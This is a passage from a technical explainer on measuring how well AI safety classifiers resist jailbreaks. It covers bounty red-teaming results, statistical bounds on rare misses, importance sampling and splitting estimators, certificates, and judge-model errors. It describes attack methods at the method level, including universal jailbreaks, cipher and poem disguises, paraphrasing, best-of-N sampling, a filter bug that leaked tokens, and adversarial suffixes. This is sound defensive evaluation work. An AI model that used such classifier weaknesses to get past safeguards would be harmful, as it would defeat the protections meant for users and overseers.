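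Dependence between tries can also help the attacker. If exactly 2 of 100 disguises work, an attacker who tries each one once is certain to succeed. Attackers who learn from each refusal may also exceed the 87% success rate for independent tries, because their later tries are better than their first.

Ranking attacks by their success rate on a single try can put them in the wrong order for an attacker who tries repeatedly. In an experiment on GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that one attack method succeeded less often than another on a single try but more often within 15 tries. They also used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate within 1,000 tries. The average error was 1.25 or 1.66 percentage points (the paper gives both figures), compared with 12 for a simple baseline. The curve they fitted applies only to the requests, attack, chatbot and judge used to produce it.

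Randomness in the chatbot's replies also affects whether repeating a harmful request can work. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful requests at different temperatures, the setting that controls this randomness. Except at the highest temperatures, the average success rate of a single try barely changed, but the success rates of individual requests became much more varied. A repeated request gets the same reply when there is no randomness, but with more randomness a request that failed once may succeed later, even if the average looks the same.

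The company can limit the number of tries, N, as well as the chance that each try succeeds, p. If it suspends an account after ten flagged outputs, an attacker whose tries each have an independent 2% chance of success has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once before losing the account. Attackers who can easily open new accounts get around this limit.

### The injury classifier of 2022

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment that measured both a classifier's ordinary miss rate and the effort needed to find a failure. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and the classifier was meant to reject continuations that introduced an injury. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, chose injuries because people without special training could easily recognise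 a failure.

The classifier went through three rounds of adversarial training. Contractors wrote some of the attacks unaided and others with a software tool, and the rest were automatic paraphrases of the contractors' work. Every version of the classifier trained on the same number of examples, so a later version could not do better just because it had more data.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
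|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in the ordinary test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| False alarm rate | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The ordinary miss rate was about 0.08% both times. A false alarm rate of 25% was acceptable because the language model wrote another sentence whenever the classifier rejected one, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. A chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests, however, would soon lose its users.

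The time to find a failure roughly doubled, while the ordinary miss rate did not visibly change. But the test found only two misses, so the true miss rate could have been anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, and it could have halved or doubled undetected. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling is a very expensive way to measure such reliable classifiers.

There is also no known way to convert minutes per failure into a miss rate in use. Suppose a contractor with the tool makes one independent try a minute. If a success takes 26 minutes on average, about 4% of tries succeed, which is nearly 50 times the ordinary miss rate. Doubling the time halves the contractors' success rate, but the ordinary miss rate depends on the sentences that the language model writes. Adversarial training could therefore slow contractors down without lowering the ordinary miss rate. To connect the two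 measures, the researchers would have needed to know how often the language model writes sentences like the contractors' successful ones.

The times also depend on who is attacking. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors did, partly because they searched differently. So 26 minutes is an average for these contractors, and a more skilled attacker might need much less time.

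The experiment also shows that a ranking based on one classifier's failures can be misleading. Ziegler and colleagues tested every version on the attacks written against every other version. Later versions missed fewer of the attacks aimed at earlier ones. But the attacks aimed at the final version worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, and the final version missed all of them because the set included only attacks that had fooled it. A ranking based only on those attacks would therefore have put the most robust classifier last.

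### Anthropic's first bounty test

Sharma and colleagues were looking for universal jailbreaks, meaning single strategies that get past the safeguards on most harmful questions in a field. Such a strategy makes successes on different questions highly dependent, because an attacker who finds it can reuse it. They ran an open-ended red-teaming test with a prize for each useful report:

- They invited 405 people from 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part.
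- The testers knew how the system was built and received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for harmful detail as the answers of a model without safeguards.
- Testers learned which of their answers counted and for most of the programme could then try once more.
- The maximum prize was $15,000 per report.

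Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the testers spent about 4,700 hours, with a 90% interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. No report contained answers to more than five questions that were as detailed as the unguarded model's.

This is good evidence that the prototype was hard to break, but it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. The choice of questions mattered too, since more than 30 reports contained answers to the easiest question and only four contained answers to the hardest. Many of the best-scoring reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading. One apparent universal jailbreak relied on a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply. Running the classifier alone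 on stored texts would not have revealed this error.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a tenth of the testers' queries on other versions of the system. The queries succeeded about 14% of the time on the chatbot without classifiers and 0.5% of the time with both an input and an output classifier. In the automated test described earlier, attacks succeeded 86% of the time on a chatbot without classifiers, but the chatbot versions and questions differed, and that test kept only attacks that worked on a model without safety training. The testers also wrote their queries to get past the classifiers, and often changed the question so much that even a model without safety training gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time. The 14% is therefore weak evidence of how well the chatbot would resist attackers who targeted it directly.

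In February 2025, Anthropic (2025) invited the public to spend a week trying to make a guarded chatbot answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to its post on the results, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four of them got through all eight questions, all in the last two days, and one of the four used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had announced cash prizes on the third day, which may explain part of the timing.

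The public test was easier in some ways than a real attack. Participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could update them and investigate suspicious accounts. Still, participants found the universal jailbreak within a week, and in fewer estimated hours than participants in the first bounty test had spent without finding one.

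### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by how often bounty testers found a high-risk vulnerability. They define this as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The 95% intervals in the table assume that discoveries are independent.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by testers | Vulnerabilities per million queries (95% interval) | Real traffic refused |
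|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 19 (10 to 32) | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 2 | 226,000 | 9 (1 to 32) | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 9 (3 to 21) | 0.036% |
| Final system, a probe followed by a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5 (0.1 to 28) | 0.050% |

All four systems refused less than 0.1% of real traffic, so none of them owed its robustness to the kind of overblocking that made the 2025 prototype impractical. The final system had the lowest rate of discovered vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single discovery. Even if the final system were as easy to break as the oldest one, testers would have about a 15% chance of finding so few vulnerabilities in it.

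The test conditions also changed. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues raised the maximum prize to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers sample questions with grading guides. The classifiers also guarded different versions of Claude. Because of these changes, the comparison doesn't meet the conditions that Chouldechova and colleagues set for comparing success rates. But the changes probably helped the testers, which would make the final system's low rate more impressive. Comparison is also difficult because the effort behind a query varies, since one tester may send thousands of automated variations while another thinks for an hour between tries.

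The number of vulnerabilities per million queries measures how hard it is to discover an attack. It is not a miss rate, because it does not measure how often the attack works afterwards. The one vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, but an attacker who had found it could have reused it until Anthropic fixed it, and could have shared it with others who had not searched for it.

The bounty results also depended on who took part. Testers found four attacks that got the oldest system to answer all eight questions, after a self-reported average of 27 hours each, and one such attack on the second system, after 100 hours. They found no universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts outside the bounty programme found some using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Bounty testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, less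 than half the time the public spent on the 2025 challenge.

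## Bounding failures too rare to appear in the test set

Suppose the invented company retrains its classifier and tests it on 500 fresh harmful outputs, and it misses none. The true miss rate could still be one in a thousand, since a classifier with that rate would catch all 500 61% of the time. The company can calculate which miss rates this result rules out, but to rule out much lower ones, it needs either far more tests or extra assumptions.

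### What a clean test rules out

If the miss rate is p and the tests are independent, the classifier catches all n outputs with probability (1 − p)^n. The exact 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 500 tests the bound is 0.60%. If the miss rate were any higher, the probability of at least one miss in those tests would be more than 95%. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

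Solving for n gives the number of clean tests that the company needs to exclude a miss rate of p:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

To exclude a failure rate of 1%, this comes to 298.07, so the company needs 299 tests. To exclude a rate of one in 100,000, it needs 299,572. If harmful outputs make up 0.1% of traffic, the company would have to review about 300 million outputs to find that many harmful ones.

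These counts apply only if the classifier misses nothing during testing. If it misses one output, the company needs 473 tests to rule out a 1% miss rate. The counts also require that whoever labels the outputs catches every miss. If a judge model detects only half of the misses, the bound doubles from 0.6% to 1.2%.

### Related test items

Suppose the 500 outputs come from 50 templates, with ten outputs each. The classifier tends to catch or miss outputs from one template together, so they provide less evidence than 500 unrelated outputs. A common correction divides n by the design effect:

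design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of outputs per template and ρ is the correlation between the results of two outputs from the same template. With ρ = 0.1 the design effect is 1.9, which leaves an effective 263 tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that this correction is only approximate here, because it comes from a formula for variance. Kaur prefers models of the dependence itself, such as the beta-binomial, which gives each template its own miss rate drawn from a Beta distribution. For the company's clean test, the two methods give these upper bounds:

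| Correlation within a template | Bound, design effect | Bound, beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.6 | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 5.8% | 5.8% |

In the last row, each template counts as a single test. The company can't tell which row applies from a test with no misses, because that test can't show whether misses cluster. It could look at older failures instead. When it held out five templates one at a time, the classifier missed 0, 0, 1, 5 and 9 of the ten outputs from each, which implies a correlation of about 0.6. Five templates are too few to estimate the correlation well, but these results suggest that the 0.6% figure is far too optimistic.

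Published results often omit the information needed for this correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that led to a harmful response, but not the share of harmful responses.

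### From the number of tests to a permitted claim

Kaur's main question is how far a clean test should shift someone's belief between two hypotheses, one that the harm rate is p and one that it is half of p. The shift depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a clean test under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower one:

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n

With p = 1% and 299 tests, Λ is 0.22, so a clean result is 4.5 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%. It is 20 times as likely at a rate of zero as at 1%. The evidence for a halved rate is weaker because a classifier with that rate would also fail sometimes.

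Kaur's table gives the number of independent, failure-free tests that each claim requires:

| Claim | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence favours half the rate by 2 to 1 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A system with rate p would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Evidence favours half the rate by 10 to 1 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
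| Evidence favours half the rate by 100 to 1 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The row a company needs depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. If it is 100 times as bad, and both hypotheses seemed equally likely beforehand, Kaur's rule requires evidence of 100 to 1. The eight public test suites Kaur examined have at most 2,100 items each. The largest could support every claim in the first column but only the weakest one in the second. If a company can run at most 100,000 tests in practice, it cannot support any claim in the last column.

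Kaur also argues, correctly, that a clean test can be stronger evidence than a single failure. In 520 tests with p = 1%, a clean result provides 3.8 bits of evidence and a single failure 2.8. Both favour the lower rate, because a system with a 1% rate would fail about five times in 520 tests. A single failure in 520 tests counts against the system only if p is below about 0.27%.

The mathematics is old, as Kaur acknowledges, and the harm rates in the power calculations are assumptions. The table is mainly useful because a company can use it to work out, before a test, what it could claim if the test found no failures.

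### When the attacker does not sample at random

The counts in the table are valid only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Kaur shows this with an extreme case. Suppose a system fails only on one kind of input, which is almost absent from the tests but makes up nearly all inputs in deployment. It will probably pass the tests and then fail almost every time in use. So without an assumption that links P to Q, a clean test on P gives no upper bound on R(Q) or R(A).

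A bound of 1% means that an attacker who samples at random from P needs at least 100 tries on average to get through. A program can make 100 tries in minutes, and an attacker who chooses inputs well may need only one.

Kaur handles adaptive attacks by counting campaigns instead of prompts. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each one after seeing the last result, has completed one trial. An independent second trial requires a different operator or random seed, starting with no information from the first. The company would need 299 unsuccessful campaigns to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of similar campaigns succeed.

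Nobody in the bounty tests described earlier came close to that. Testers spent 1,700 hours on Anthropic's final 2026 system without finding a universal jailbreak. If those hours amounted to 57 independent campaigns of 30 hours each, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 5% per campaign. If the rate were 5%, then by the repeated-tries formula, 100 attackers each running one such campaign would have a better than 99% chance of at least one success.

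Failed campaigns are good evidence of safety only if the attackers would have succeeded against an unsafe system. Kaur therefore recommends measuring how often the same procedure succeeds against a known unsafe system and against an acceptable one. If those rates were, say, 90% and 10%, a campaign would be nine times as likely to fail against the acceptable system as against the unsafe one. If they were 90% and 85%, it would be only 1.5 times as likely.

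Kaur gives no bound for attack families that nobody has collected, although the paper's reporting template includes the success rate on families held out of the known set. The company could treat each family as one trial. If its classifier caught everything from all 40 published methods that Guo and colleagues collected, the upper bound on the share of new methods that get through would still be 7%. This bound assumes that new methods are like random draws from the same population as the first 40, but attackers design new methods because the old ones stopped working.

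### Importance sampling

A company can use importance sampling to estimate failure rates far below 3/n. It draws test inputs from a distribution G that favors likely failures, then weights each result by P(x)/G(x), the importance weight described earlier, so that the average estimates R(P).

Suppose one harmful output in 10,000 contains a cipher, and the classifier misses half of these and nothing else. The true miss rate is one in 20,000, and a random sample of 500 harmful outputs has only a 5% chance of containing a cipher. If the company instead puts ciphers in half of its 500 tests, the classifier misses about 125. Each miss has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 125 × 0.0002/500, or one in 20,000, with a margin of error of about 15%.

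However, the company has to know which kinds of output the classifier misses. Suppose the classifier also misses every harmful poem, and one output in 1,000 is a poem. Because half of the tests now contain ciphers, poems appear half as often as before, and the company would see none 78% of the time. Its estimate would then be about 21 times too low, with a narrow margin of error that gave the company no reason to doubt it. If one poem did appear, it would have a weight of 2, which is 10,000 times that of a cipher, and the estimate would jump to about four times the true rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that an estimator can collapse even while it finds more failures than random sampling does.

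*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), an early study, compared methods for estimating how often very small language models, with up to four layers, would choose a particular token on random input. The true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only 65,536 model calls. Importance sampling beat the alternatives, but the inputs were sequences of independently drawn tokens, which are much simpler than real prompts.

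*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to whole replies from larger models. They sample replies to a fixed harmful question from a version of the model whose activations they have shifted to make harmful replies more likely. They then weight each reply by how probable it is under the original model. This matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

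The company could use this approach to estimate how often its chatbot writes a harmful reply that the classifier lets through, although Angell and colleagues tested chatbots without classifiers. They also needed access to the model's weights and relied on a judge model to recognise harm. Some of their estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which is too small to confirm with the 10,000 ordinary samples they used as a check.

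Importance sampling can also show that models with excellent scores differ in reliability. On one template of school mathematics problems, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found failure rates of 0.025% for one language model and 0.061% for another. When a model never failed, the paper reported an upper limit of 5.3 failures per million at an evaluation size of one million. The rule of three would give a smaller upper limit, 3 per million, because it uses 95% confidence, whereas 5.3 per million matches the upper end of a two-sided 99% interval.

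### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting replaces one very rare event with a series of more common ones. The company's classifier misses a harmful output when its score s is at or below the threshold τ. The company can choose falling levels L₁ > L₂ > … > τ and multiply the probabilities of reaching each level from the one before:

miss rate = Pr(s ≤ L₁) × Pr(s ≤ L₂ | s ≤ L₁) × … × Pr(s ≤ τ | s ≤ the last level)

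In practice it would follow these steps:

1. Generate 1,000 harmful outputs from P and score them.
2. Set L₁ so that the lowest-scoring tenth of the outputs fall below it.
3. Copy those 100 outputs until there are 1,000 again, and randomly change each copy. Undo any change that raises the score above L₁ or makes the text harmless.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with lower levels until at least a tenth of the outputs score at or below τ.
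5. Multiply the shares.

Five levels, each with a conditional probability of one tenth, give an estimated miss rate of one in 100,000 from 5,000 tests. The standard error would be about 21% of the estimate if the copies were independent, but they are not, so it is larger in practice. Kaur says that a method would shift the limit on what tests can establish if the number of tests it needs grew more slowly than 1/p. Splitting can meet that condition when the company can specify P.

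Step 3 is difficult for text. The random changes must preserve the distribution P, and nobody has an exact formula for the distribution of real harmful text. The judge model also has to be very reliable, because the easiest way to lower a score is to make the text harmless.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, change a model's activations instead of editing text. They compared this approach with earlier methods on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no failures and estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which removed the zeros but would be impossible in real use. Their splitting method gave less biased estimates than the best existing activation method, but the estimates varied more, partly because the assumed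 distribution of activations was not quite right. The existing method usually overestimated, and it scored better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily than overestimates. A company that worries mainly about missed attacks might reasonably prefer it.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, define an artificial distribution of prompts so that splitting can be used without access to a model's activations. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long replies. But they warn that these probabilities do not estimate how often this happens in deployment, and the results changed considerably with the prompt distribution. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), which shifts sampling toward informative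 partly written replies, describes the field as at an early stage.

### Extrapolating the tail

Extrapolation estimates the risk from queries more dangerous than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with each query's elicitation probability p(x), the chance that a model's reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert this into a score

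ψ(x) = −ln(−ln p(x))

and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores in the test:

ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

To forecast the most dangerous of n queries, they set the share to 1/n and solve for ψ. The line is an approximation from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, and is reasonable for many but not all distributions.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability p of at least one in 10,000, and the top 0.1% have a p of at least one in 1,000. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, when queries become ten times rarer. Two more tenfold steps, each reducing it by a quarter, bring it to 3.9, so the forecast elicitation probability for the most dangerous of 100,000 queries is about 2%. A company could similarly fit the classifier scores of the harmful outputs closest to its threshold.

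Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and it underestimated the truth 34% of the time. A simpler method that fits all the scores, not just the highest, underestimated it 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but only a proxy for the probability of harmful replies in general.

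The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not study distribution shifts or attackers who adapt. In the example above, suppose 100 of the 100,000 deployment queries use a new cipher that works half the time. Those queries would have an elicitation probability of 50%, and the 2% forecast would be far too low. The ten highest test scores contain no information about such queries because the test set did not include any.

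Angell and colleagues also report accurate forecasts for unseen queries, using 309 questions with 25 paraphrases each. But they assigned paraphrases to the test and deployment sets at random, so nearly every question appeared in both. The same leakage makes estimates from random folds too optimistic, so the results provide little evidence that the forecasts would be accurate for new questions.

Few studies compare forecasts with real deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* is one that does. Its simulation was better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. But it was not better on average at predicting the actual rates than assuming that the previous model's rate would continue.

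### What a robustness certificate adds

The methods above estimate how often a classifier fails. A robustness certificate proves that it doesn't fail on any version of a given text within a stated set of changes S(x):

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x)

Attacks can give only a lower bound on adversarial risk, while certificates give an upper bound. Suppose attacks get past the classifier on 85 of the company's 500 harmful outputs, and certificates rule out successful attacks on 350 of the others. The adversarial risk on these outputs is then between 17% and 30%, provided that both use the same S(x).

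*S-GBT* (2026) certifies text classifiers against an attacker who can replace any number of words with synonyms. For a 20-word sentence with eight synonyms per word, the set of possible versions, S(x), contains 9²⁰, or about 12 billion billion. Nobody can test them all, so a certificate has to bound how much the classifier's output can change across the whole set.

*CluCERT* (2025) uses randomized smoothing, in which the classifier votes on many randomly altered copies of a text. A simplified version shows why this can give a guarantee. Suppose the classifier sees only ten randomly chosen words of a 100-word text each time and votes "harmful" on 80% of the copies. If an attacker changes three words, about 27% of the copies contain at least one changed word. Even if all those votes switched, at least 53% would still be "harmful", which is a majority. The guarantee covers every change to three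 words, but not four. The company must also estimate the 80% from a finite number of copies.

A narrative rewrite may change all 100 words. To cover it, S(x) would have to include every text with the same harmful meaning, and nobody has a formal test for which texts those are. Synonym sets are a poor substitute. *S-GBT* builds a word's set from its nearest neighbours in an embedding space, but words with opposite meanings are often close together because they appear in similar contexts. Allowing more changes doesn't work either, because some would make the text harmless, and a classifier that kept the same label would then be wrong.

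Small changes in wording can also greatly affect the failure rate. Angell and colleagues asked another language model to paraphrase harmful questions, without trying to make them more likely to elicit harmful replies. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, paraphrasing raised the chance of a harmful reply from a Llama model from about one in eight million to 28%. These figures describe a chatbot, not a classifier, but they show why a guarantee for one wording may not hold for another with the same meaning.

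Within limits, a certificate works against an attacker who does not sample at random. If the company could certify all 500 of its harmful outputs, and they were independent draws from P, the zero-failure bound would apply to the certificates. With 95% confidence, at most 0.6% of harmful outputs from P would have a version in S(x) that gets past the classifier, however the attacker searched for it. This bound does not cover an attacker who starts from a new kind of output or makes a change outside S(x).

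## Estimating error after deployment with few human labels

Once the invented company deploys its classifier, it receives unlabeled inputs from Q, including whatever attackers send. The company can afford to have people read only a few thousand outputs a month. Judge models, second classifiers and statistical alarms can help it estimate error from so few human labels, but each relies on an assumption that an attacker may be able to break.

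### Why reviewing flagged outputs is not enough

Suppose the chatbot writes a million outputs in a month, 1,000 of them harmful. The classifier catches 800 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 9,990 harmless ones. Reviewers who read everything it flagged would learn that its precision is 7.4%. They would not learn its miss rate, which is

miss rate = M / (800 + M)

where M is the number of harmful outputs among the unflagged ones. Here M is 200, so the miss rate is 20%. But the flagged outputs would look practically the same if M were 16 and the miss rate 2%.

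Reviewers therefore have to read some of the unflagged outputs. If they read a random 2,000 of the 989,210, they have a 67% chance of finding nothing harmful. If they do find nothing, the zero-failure bound still allows up to about 1,480 missed outputs, or a miss rate of 65%.

A score-stratified audit puts more of the reviews where misses are likely. The company sorts the unflagged outputs into groups by score, samples each group at its own rate and computes

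estimated M = Σ (outputs in the group × share of the reviewed ones that are harmful)

Suppose 180 of the 200 missed outputs are among the 10,000 that scored closest to the threshold. If reviewers read 1,000 of those, they find about 18 harmful ones. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 180 misses in this group, with a margin of error of about 80. The company can conclude that its miss rate is at least about 11%, far above the 2% from cross-validation.

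The audit cannot give a useful upper limit on the number of misses. If reviewers read another 1,000 of the 979,210 outputs with lower scores, they will almost certainly find no misses, but there could still be up to about 2,900 in that group. The company should sample the group anyway, because it would contain any harmful outputs disguised well enough to get very low scores, and without sampling it, reviewers could not find them.

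### Correcting labels from a judge model

A judge model can read far more outputs than people can, but it makes mistakes of its own. Its sensitivity is 1 minus its miss rate, and its specificity is 1 minus its false alarm rate. If θ is the true harmful share, the share p that the judge marks is

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity)(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

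Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It is exact if the company knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity. When harm is rare, though, a small error in the specificity changes the answer completely. Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity marks 6% of the outputs of a second, riskier product:

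| Specificity | Implied harmful share |
|---|---|
| 96% | 2.3% |
| 95% | 1.2% |
| 94% | 0% |
| 93% | −1.2%, which is impossible |

The company has to estimate the judge's specificity from human-labelled outputs. If 500 harmless outputs are labelled and the observed specificity is 95%, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives an interval for the harmful share of roughly 0% to 3.4%, even if the judge classifies millions of outputs. Reducing the margin to half a percentage point would require labelling about 10,000 harmless outputs. Without a judge, labelling about 1,800 random outputs would give the same margin. Lee and colleagues also find that a judge improves on human labels alone only for some combinations of sensitivity, specificity and true rate.

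Using the judge would save work if the company could measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them every month. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when the mix of outputs changes, while some alternatives do not. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that this holds only if the judge's error rates stay the same on the new outputs. If they change, the resulting bias is proportional to 1/J, where J is the denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1.

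Fiedler had two judges grade two language models' answers to questions from a benchmark of academic subjects. On mathematics, J was similar for both models. On biology, one judge had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. In one case, when the judge's error rates on one model's answers were reused to correct the other's score, the corrected comparison confidently favoured the worse model. In a simulation with a similar difference in J, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates gave a result further from the truth than using the raw judge labels.

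### How judges fail on attacks

Reusing a judge's error rates is riskiest when attackers change what the judge reads. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), presented at ICML, tested this with 6,642 human-verified labels. The study ran five attacks on four open-weight language models, using 100 harmful requests, and compared the human labels with the verdicts of four judges.

On a subset of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, many of the judges' results were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Changing the threshold would not have helped much, because one judge's AUC on replies from a Llama model ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. On balanced data, 57% accuracy means J is 0.14, so correction turns an error of one percentage point in the marked share into an error of seven points.

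A judge's errors can reverse conclusions about attacks. One method, best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the reply that the judge rates most harmful, so it also picks out replies that the judge wrongly rates as harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of any attack according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

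The title overstates how bad judges are in general. People labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already marked as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the four judges would probably be more accurate on all replies. For the same reason, the study can't show how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed, which is the same problem the company has with flagged outputs. It does show that StrongREJECT's precision was only 22%, since people labelled 1,437 of the 6,642 replies it marked as harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside that count, apparently by mistake.) The labellers also counted a reply as harmful if it complied with the request, even if its instructions would not work, so a judge with a stricter definition would disagree with some of their labels.

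### Combining judge labels with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference does not need the judge's old error rates, because people label a fresh random sample of the traffic in question. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed it to give valid confidence intervals whatever model supplies the predictions. For a harmful share, the estimate is

human share in the sample + λ × (judge's share in all traffic − judge's share in the sample)

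Suppose people find 12 harmful outputs in a random sample of 1,000, or 1.2%. The judge marks 6.2% of the same sample as harmful but only 6.0% of all traffic, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too many harmful-looking outputs. The estimate falls to 1.0% with λ = 1 and stays at 1.2% with λ = 0, where the judge has no effect.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. The judge's mistakes affect both of its shares equally on average, so they cancel. But a noisy judge can make the estimate much less precise. The table shows how many human labels would give the same precision without a judge as 1,000 labels give with one, if 1.2% of outputs are harmful and the judge reads unlimited traffic.

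| Judge | Equivalent labels, λ = 1 | Equivalent labels, best λ |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 95% | 240 | 1,175 (λ = 0.18) |
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 99.9% | 5,400 | 5,600 (λ = 0.91) |

With λ = 1, using the first judge would waste three-quarters of the human labeling. *PPI++* (2023) therefore chooses λ from the data, so that a poor judge gets little weight. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ was much more stable than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the judge's error rates differed between models.

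*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) states that the method still relies on the i.i.d. assumption for both the human sample and the rest of the traffic, so a sample from last month doesn't correct the judge for this month's attacks. The method also doesn't solve the problem of rare misses. In the company's main product, 1,000 random unflagged outputs contain 0.2 misses on average, so most samples of that size would contain none to test whether the judge recognises them.

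When misses are rare, the company can use the judge to choose which outputs people read. If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity read all 989,210 unflagged outputs, it would mark about 180 of the 200 harmful ones and about 990 harmless ones. People could check all 1,170 in a month, but they would still need to check a random sample of the rest for harmful outputs that both models missed.

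### Estimates that use no deployment labels

Privacy rules may prevent people from reading any traffic. The company then has to infer errors from the classifier's behaviour or from other models.

One method estimates error from the classifier's confidence. In cross-validation the classifier was wrong on 1.05% of outputs, so the company finds the confidence level below which 1.05% of the validation outputs fall. If 3% of next month's outputs fall below that level, the company estimates a 3% error rate. This works only if the relationship between confidence and error stays the same. An attack that makes the classifier confidently wrong lowers the estimate. The method also gives only the total error rate, and most of the company's errors are false alarms.

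Another method compares two classifiers. When they disagree about an output, exactly one of them is wrong, so

error of A + error of B = share on which they disagree + 2 × share on which both are wrong

If classifiers A and B disagree on 0.5% of outputs, their average error is at least 0.25%, but it could be far higher if they make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were almost unanimous on several kinds of harmful request but consistently wrong.

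Disagreement can be more useful for catching individual attacks. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, used an automated attack that adds 20 tokens to a harmful prompt and keeps changing them to lower a classifier's score. The target classifier scored 49 of 100 attacked prompts as safe. A second classifier, Llama Guard, disagreed strongly enough to raise an alarm on 37 of those 49. Random tokens of the same length raised only 6 alarms.

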